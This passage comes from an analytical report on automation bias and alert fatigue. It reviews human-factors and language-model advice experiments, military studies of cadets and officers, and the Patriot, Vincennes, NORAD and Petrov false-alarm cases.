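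Matching is a bad policy when a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because then either every alarm is worth a response or none is. With the invented warning system from the previous section, a staff that answered alerts in proportion to their precision would answer about one in 22, including some false alarms, and catch only about four of the 95 attacks that set off an alert. Bliss's participants had little at stake, and people who could lose a ship by ignoring one true alarm might well respond to more alarms.

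Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect of useful automation "disuse" and put much of the blame for it on designers. They trace it commonly to false alarms that occur because whoever set the alarm threshold did not consider the base rate, or how often the event being detected actually happens.

Frequent false alarms and frequent misses should affect an alert system's users differently. Dixon and Wickens tested this in 2006 with people flying simulated drones. They distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when none does. False alarms mainly reduced compliance, and misses mainly reduced reliance, because people who had seen the machine miss things went back to watching the raw data. But in a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance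 and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots were likewise less likely to comply with traffic alerts that were often false. They suggested more research on likelihood alerting, in which the system displays an estimate of how likely the threat is instead of giving a plain alarm. A busy operator would still have to interpret that estimate.

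### Controllers who did not stop listening

The cry-wolf effect does not appear to be an automatic reaction to false alarms, since a study of air traffic controllers did not find it. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records of 497 computer alerts at five control facilities, each warning that two aircraft seemed likely to pass too close. They checked whether the aircraft then changed course, and how soon. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Often they had already acted before the alert sounded.

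That last finding probably explains the others. The controllers had been following the aircraft themselves, so they could check each alert against what they already knew. More than half the alerts were true, a far higher share than any detector of rare attacks is likely to achieve. And a comparison of five facilities can reveal only a fairly strong effect. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled people with their own view of the situation can cope with many false alarms, but much weaker evidence about a headquarters officer who sees only the alert.

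Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, studied upper airspace in West Africa, where a system with more than eleven kinds of alarm produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in eleven months. They warn that if false conflict alerts are frequent and share a sound with other alarms, controllers may start to disregard them all, including the reliable ones.

### Whether one account covers both faults

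Over-trust in machines and dismissal of their alerts are better explained by how people allocate attention than as opposite ends of a single scale of trust. People learn how often it is useful to check the raw data when there is no alert, and how often it is useful to drop other work when there is one, and they divide their effort accordingly. They stop searching the raw data if the absence of an alert has nearly always meant safety, and they stop interrupting their other work if alerts have nearly always been false.

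On this account, a single machine can produce both faults in the same person. The invented warning system's silence is nearly always right and its alerts are nearly always false, so an operator might reasonably stop watching the sensor feed and also stop responding quickly to alerts. Raising or lowering the operator's general trust in the machine to correct this would make one of the two habits worse.

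Learning which responses work best explains much of how operators treat alerts, but habit and general impressions of the machine clearly matter too. People whose automation consistently missed 44% of malfunctions had plenty of reason to check, yet they caught few of the malfunctions it missed. Skitka's students thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The 2007 finding that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance suggests that people partly form one overall opinion of a machine and apply it to everything the machine does.

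### Experiments with AI assistants

In the classic experiments, a person could verify what the aid reported with one look at a gauge. An AI assistant may give a paragraph of analysis, which can take longer to check than doing the work from scratch. Lyell and Coiera, whose review focuses on the difficulty of verification, suggest that this difficulty can produce automation bias even when a person has only one task. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in 2012, with a particular interest in medicine, and estimated from a few of them that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

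Experiments with language models show the same tendency. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73%, against about 85% for those who received correct advice. Part of that gap would also appear with bad advice from a person, but the trial couldn't measure how much because it had no group working from a colleague's mistaken notes. Still, the bad advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they were free to ignore it and had been trained to use AI.

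Explanations do not reliably help users catch such errors. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions, and adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent rationale attached to an alert is therefore weak evidence that the alert is true, whereas a link to the original image or intercept gives a staff officer something to check.

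Telling operators how confident a model is looks more promising, provided the stated confidence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method would fail if the model had high confidence in a wrong answer, which an adversary could cause by deceiving the model's sensors.

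Another approach is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 alongside other ways to make people think first, such as delaying the advice. Together these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people disliked them and tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. Kahn and colleagues also had cadets answer before seeing the advice, which showed what each cadet would have done without it. However, someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against a machine that is right, so answering first could replace some commission errors with algorithm aversion. It also takes time, and it can't be used when the alert is the only sign of a threat.

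## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from students and airline pilots, and armed forces could object that it doesn't apply to soldiers, who train for decisions under pressure. Four recent research projects tested military personnel or military decisions. They mostly study recommendations, such as an aircraft identification or a proposed strike, so their findings apply more to decision-support systems than to warning alerts.

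### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Military Academy, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The cadets judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. Obstructions covered part of each picture, and in the five harder rounds they could completely hide one of the three features.

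After answering, the cadet usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A note described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing that testing and training. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, the note and whether the advice was correct, so about half the advice was wrong. The cadet could then keep or change the first answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice and could not revise the answer.

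The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the same task in 2022. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias was worst among people with a little background in AI and weaker among those with more. This pattern is like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. For the comparison with cadets, the researchers kept only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

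| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds coded as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

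Because cadets gave a first answer before receiving the algorithm's advice, Kahn and colleagues could distinguish commission errors, in which the advice led a cadet to abandon a correct answer, from cases in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. The researchers counted these errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer.

The paper gives two sets of switching rates without reconciling them, but in both, the cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public. They also followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression provides little evidence for the role of AI exposure, because neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who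 followed wrong advice. However, the regression could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the 2024 study.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52% right in practice, where guessing would have got 50%, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became familiar in that time. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

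The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from the algorithm and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

### Why the aversion figure is doubtful

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the number of trials casts doubt on this. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and an algorithm advised in four rounds out of nine. About 524 trials should therefore have included algorithmic advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

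The advice would have been correct in about 258 of those trials, and the researchers coded 229 trials as rejections of correct advice. Cadets who got 77% right in practice are unlikely to have needed correcting that often. In most of the 229 trials, the cadet's answer was probably already right and matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

The same way of counting makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because the 3.9% is a share of all these trials, including those with correct advice. The model's 8.3% covers only trials with wrong advice, but it still includes cadets whose first answer was wrong in the same way. If participants were about as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to change a correct answer about one time in nine, and members of the public about one time in three. This rough calculation supports the finding that the cadets were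 less easily misled.

Kahn and colleagues could not determine how averse participants were to the machine, acknowledging that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, even if they don't distrust the machine. The researchers also could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Israeli personnel judging strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest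 when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

When participants received more detailed information, the gap disappeared. According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, explanatory features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. A reader commenting on that post says the detail consisted of three pieces of source data, shown only in the second experiment. If so, the evidence for explanations comes from comparing two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

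These experiments are the closest to real targeting work and had far more participants than the West Point study. They are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. But a strike in an experiment has no aftermath, so no one can check whether approving it was right, and the participants' caution about the system may have been sensible.

The finding also compares two sources, so it offers little evidence of how carefully people examined either. Suppose participants approved 90% of strikes proposed by officers and 80% of those proposed by the machine. They would have favoured the officers but still approved most of the machine's proposals. Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the actual gap but not its size.

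According to the same reader's comment, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, whether a recommendation is approved depends partly on who is on shift.

### Labels on a screen and officers' stated trust

In 2024, the Australian team of Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied "vision AI" in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. This software tracks objects and labels them as a person, a vehicle or a building, but does not recommend an action. Participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes, some with the software and some without, and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. The labels did not significantly improve or worsen their choices.

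The researchers limit this result to fairly simple situations in which people feel sure of what they see. A "vehicle" label adds little for someone already looking at an obvious vehicle. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the same team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) gives the example of software that draws a soldier's attention to weapons or camouflage. Such software could matter more when the soldier would otherwise notice nothing, which is also when the soldier would find it hardest to check.

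Senior officers' opinions are easier to collect than their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army had adopted in a hypothetical large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the casualties it caused and who regulated it. The officers rated how much they trusted each version of the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

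Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Both American and international regulation also raised trust. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest casualty level than at the lowest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

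Like the Israeli participants, these officers became more reluctant as the harm to civilians increased. But Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that a technology will perform reliably, and a weapon can perform reliably and still kill many civilians. Some officers were probably rating their approval of the result rather than their trust in the technology. An earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow found a similar mixture of trust in AI and conservative views about its use and oversight. These answers don't show whether the same people would catch a wrong recommendation at a console.

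### The 20-second approvals

Press reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe much less caution. Responsible Statecraft summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, a system that reportedly gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. *Black Box Warfare* also mentions this reporting, in a passage that another reader quotes under Schneier's post. The passage refers to more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and to operators who trusted the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

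In a footnote citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Mimran, a specialist in military technology and law, also described a slower process, telling SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations where experts weighed the intelligence, risks, military gain and legality of a target. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, only a commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military.

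These replies don't establish how long Lavender's operators took. SIGNAL Media's article discusses Gospel, a different Israeli system, and the deliberations Mimran attended may not have been typical. Both a rule about who decides and the footnote's explanation are compatible with a 20-second decision. If commanders have ruled that a certain score is enough, an operator has little left to judge and can approve quickly without a strong opinion of the machine.

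RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the Israeli military probably had a probability threshold for accepting targets, and warns that a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military connections says that target officers apparently accept a probability of 80%. Even if the system's probabilities were accurate, one in five targets at that threshold would be a mistake. The reporting doesn't settle how long reviews took, but the dispute is partly about whether to blame the operators or the people who set the rule.

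### How both accounts could be true

Soldiers could prefer human intelligence in an experiment and still approve a machine's targets within seconds on duty. Participants can refuse a strike without consequences, but on duty someone may be waiting for the answer, the target may move, and a soldier may have to explain a refusal to a superior. Participants also know that researchers will study their answers, which may encourage them to look careful.

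A unit's routine can override what its members think. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in senior decisions, not in any one operator's bias. Surveying the operators would not reveal this fault, because they might all sincerely say they distrust the machine while following an order to act on its output.

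Workload may matter even more. Reviewing 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, while ten minutes each would take nearly 6,200. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds a hundred targets a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. Unless a military adds reviewers as fast as targets increase, each target gets less attention, however sceptical the reviewers are.

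The stakes are a less convincing explanation, because the reports about Lavender concern strikes that killed many civilians. Participants in the Israeli experiments were most reluctant when expected collateral damage was high, so operators might have been expected to rush only the less harmful strikes.

### Conditions the experiments did not test

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how they would respond at the end of a night shift or to the hundredth recommendation of the day. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey lacked the anxiety and lost sleep of a real crisis. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable in such conditions, when time is short and information is incomplete. If that is right, experiments with rested participants overestimate how many errors a final approver will catch.

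Months of use could change behaviour in either direction. Half the advice the cadets received was wrong, but an operator may use a system that is nearly always right. The laboratory work on rare failures suggests that such an operator would gradually stop checking. Visible mistakes could make operators check more, and Lushenko cites research in which people began with high trust in AI and lost it as errors accumulated.

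Rank also played no part in the decisions in these studies. Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, and Lushenko's senior officers filled in a questionnaire. No participant had to tell a general that the general's preferred system was wrong, or approve a recommendation that a superior had already endorsed.

The studies also didn't examine review at several levels, where a slight aversion to machine alerts could add up. If each of the three reviewers in series described earlier passed 70% of true alerts instead of 80% because the alerts came from a machine, the share reaching the commander would fall from about half to about a third. Each reviewer might instead approve alerts quickly because two others will look. Experiments on individuals can't show which of these a military should expect.

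It is also uncertain how far findings about strikes apply to warnings. Participants hesitated most when approving a strike would kill civilians, and forwarding an alert to the next desk does far less harm. An officer who is slow to approve a strike a machine recommends may therefore be willing to pass on its alert, but hesitate again if the alert calls for mobilising an army.

### Whether more acceptance is an improvement

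The Israeli researchers present explanations as a way to reduce algorithm aversion. Reducing it helps only if people accept more good recommendations without accepting bad ones just as readily. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and reviewers approve 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates to 80%, reviewers approve 180 more right recommendations and 20 more wrong ones. That is a gain only if a wrong strike does less than nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

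If explanations instead raised approval of right recommendations to 80% and cut approval of wrong ones to 30%, there would be 180 more correct approvals and 30 fewer wrong ones. An experiment that measured only willingness to approve would record less aversion in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need recommendations that they know to be right or wrong, which the West Point study had.

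Yet one of that study's encouraging findings has the same weakness. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so knowing the testing status didn't help cadets decide whether to switch. Paying attention to a system's test record is useful when the record is accurate and the tests resemble wartime conditions, but it would also make a cadet easier to mislead with an exaggerated claim about testing.

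## Records of air-defence and missile-warning systems

Unlike the participants in those experiments, air-defence and missile-warning crews can get a pilot killed by trusting a machine or lose a ship by doubting one, and governments investigate when they do. Four cases have left a detailed public record: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the USS Vincennes incident of 1988, the false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. Official inquiries cover the first three, while the account of Petrov's decision comes largely from interviews he gave years later.

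### A Tornado over Kuwait

The US Army's Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise a shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, though crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary.

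In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a battery's screen showed one heading straight for the crew. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

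This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. The inquiry board found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and should have been narrower, based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

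The crew had little other information. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its battalion's data, not that it fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

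The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were watching up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a unit that had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

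The crew acted on a false alarm, which makes this a commission error. Automation bias is harder to establish, because the crew had almost no independent evidence to weigh against the symbol. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and shown no negligence. The RAF board listed those same rules among the causes of the accident. Both findings can be right, because the rules could have been flawed even if the crew followed them correctly.

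### An F/A-18 near Karbala

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote it.

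On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

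In Hawley's account, nobody meant to order a launch. The tactical director at the battalion's command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. On this account, the new safeguard had turned an order that sounded like preparation into the decision to fire. A commander knowingly ordered a shot at what seemed to be a missile if the official summary is right.

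The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker to search for its target at close range, then found the F/A-18. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating near each other and following the same aircraft.

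The operators treated the reports as independent, but the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and their signals may have caused each other's error. If so, the second battery's report confirmed very little.

Investigators also disagreed about blame. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. He considers the recommendation hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

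The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if one had, an order meant to stop crews from acting on false alarms could have kept them from responding to a real one.

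### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every missile. About 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could kill somebody.

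The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but in this war many friendly aircraft were flying. The encrypted IFF mode also "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. If IFF failed on one sortie in a hundred, friendly aircraft would have failed to identify themselves on about 410 sorties, compared with nine missiles. An aircraft's failure to answer was therefore much weaker evidence that it was hostile than the crews' procedures implied.

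The board lacked the data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns. It still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training.

### Hawley's argument about training

General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that a crew can. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its operating mode. The crew can legally refuse to fire, but they can't judge well when to refuse if they don't know when the computer is likely to be wrong.

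Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's origins. Its automatic mode borrowed logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where civilian or friendly aircraft were unlikely to appear. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace. Automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust automatic mode, cut training and staffed Patriot crews with less experienced people.

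Hawley described the risks in a 1992 working paper, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in 2003. He says similar errors still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the test departs from its script. However, he gives no counts, and he concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting the kinds of error but very bad at predicting when errors will occur or how many there will be.

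The Tornado case fits Hawley's argument only in part. The crew had met the Army's training standard, and their worst handicap was a shortage of information. An expert with the same screen, the same silent aircraft and the same minute to decide might also have fired. Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising such a system. Without a standard set in advance, anyone can call a crew inadequately trained after it makes a mistake, and no accident could count against the argument.

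He doesn't want people approving every shot. He also regards too little trust in the automation as a danger, because operators who intervene too often could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

### Correct data aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship had Aegis, then one of the US Navy's newest combat systems. The crew first marked the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes from learning of it to firing.

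The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how evidence that the airliner was an Iranian fighter seemed to build up. A sailor's console picked up an IFF signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. One officer suggested it was a commercial aircraft, but nobody else challenged the identification. The airliner was about 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, didn't answer radio warnings and kept flying towards the ship. When it was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, another sailor reported that it was losing altitude, and Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The airliner was actually above 13,000 feet and climbing. All 290 people aboard died.

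Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly. Kahn and colleagues' claim that it also identified the aircraft as civilian is doubtful. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". On his account, Aegis gave the crew no civilian identification to reject, which makes the case poor evidence of algorithm aversion. Rogers would still have been better informed if his crew had reported what their displays showed, so the case is good evidence that over-trust isn't the only danger.

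The crew may have trusted one reading too much. The airliner was not sending the F-14 signal. The sailor had aimed the IFF query at the Bandar Abbas area, and the query's range setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have let the console pick up a different aircraft. The crew may therefore have attributed a correctly identified signal to the wrong aircraft.

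The "descending" report has several explanations. Congressional and Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to see the attack they expected. Ding describes a reconstruction in which the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have read accurate data about the Navy aircraft, not the airliner. Someone may also have mistaken the shrinking distance for altitude. Three other crew members supported the report, but investigators could not tell whether they had done so independently.

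Crowe argued that none of these mistakes was decisive, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified contact as hostile anyway. He may be right, but the claim can't be tested, and Crowe was not a detached reviewer. He had initially told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, and the investigation contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

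He recommended that a senior air-warfare officer on the ship confirm or reject important reports, especially those that changed the assessment of the situation just before firing. This remedy is more precise than telling sailors to trust the system more, or to trust it less. Checking the altitude again would probably have taken only a few seconds.

The crew of the Vincennes acted on a false alarm, the first of the four failures, but much of that alarm came from their own misreading of accurate data.

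### Missile attacks that existed only on screens

NORAD's staff, who had more time and more sources, handled false alarms better. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and a threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm within minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard.

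Ding notes that a ground station suffered a momentary circuit failure at the same time. A second source helps staff only if it is working when the first one fails.

On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later, more. The command's duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's command post received its own indication of submarine launches. A computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. This equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. When the fault returned three days later, the crews started their engines again despite the earlier false alarm.

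These faults were in the computers and communications, so they showed up when officers compared their displays with the data their posts received directly from the sensors. The conference also let officers discover that their screens disagreed. If a sensor had picked up something misleading, the raw data would have contained the same error at every post.

Hart and Goldwater list four events that reached a threat assessment conference, two of which involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to threaten the United States. Because these missiles were real, the officers had to decide where they were going and what the launches meant.

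Officers correctly concluded all four times that there was no attack, so these cases do not answer Hart and Goldwater's question about a real attack. Prior expectation also helped the officers, because no crisis on those days made a surprise attack seem likely. During a crisis, they might have found the same screens more convincing and needed more evidence to dismiss them.

### What Petrov's decision proves

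Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

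Petrov later gave interviewers several reasons for reporting the alert as a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although they could not have detected a missile until it rose above the horizon. He also described the decision as a guess with about even odds.

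Petrov's decision shows that a person can stop a false alarm by using knowledge that the machine lacks. People often cite it as proof that a human should review a machine's alerts, but it doesn't establish that such review is reliable. Petrov himself thought that his training as an engineer had helped, and that a different officer on duty that night might have passed the alarm up the chain of command.

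The reasoning that led Stanislav Petrov to dismiss a false alert in 1983 could also have led him to dismiss a true one. A small first strike against Soviet leaders or command posts would not have matched his expectation of how a war would begin. An officer who refused to believe any missile alert would have been right in 1983, and also at NORAD in 1979 and 1980. Because no real attack occurred, we can't tell from these cases whether the officers showed good judgement or would have dismissed any alert.

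Petrov was probably not the only barrier to war. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. Russia had reason to make its old procedures sound safe, so this doesn't prove that senior officers would have waited for radar confirmation. But the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is true only if they would not have waited.

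In all four cases, people mostly decided in line with what they expected. The Patriot crews had been watching for missiles and had reason to expect them, and the Vincennes crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend. NORAD's officers had no particular reason to expect war, while Petrov expected that any war would start with far more missiles. These expectations led to disaster in 2003 and 1988 and to the right decision in the other two cases. Time and independent information also mattered, but the cases are too few and too different to separate the effects of these factors.

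### Army practice, Navy practice and the software

Patriot and Aegis can identify targets automatically, recommend engagements, or fire unless somebody stops them. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that organisations can build automation bias into their routines. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training relied on rote drills. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail.

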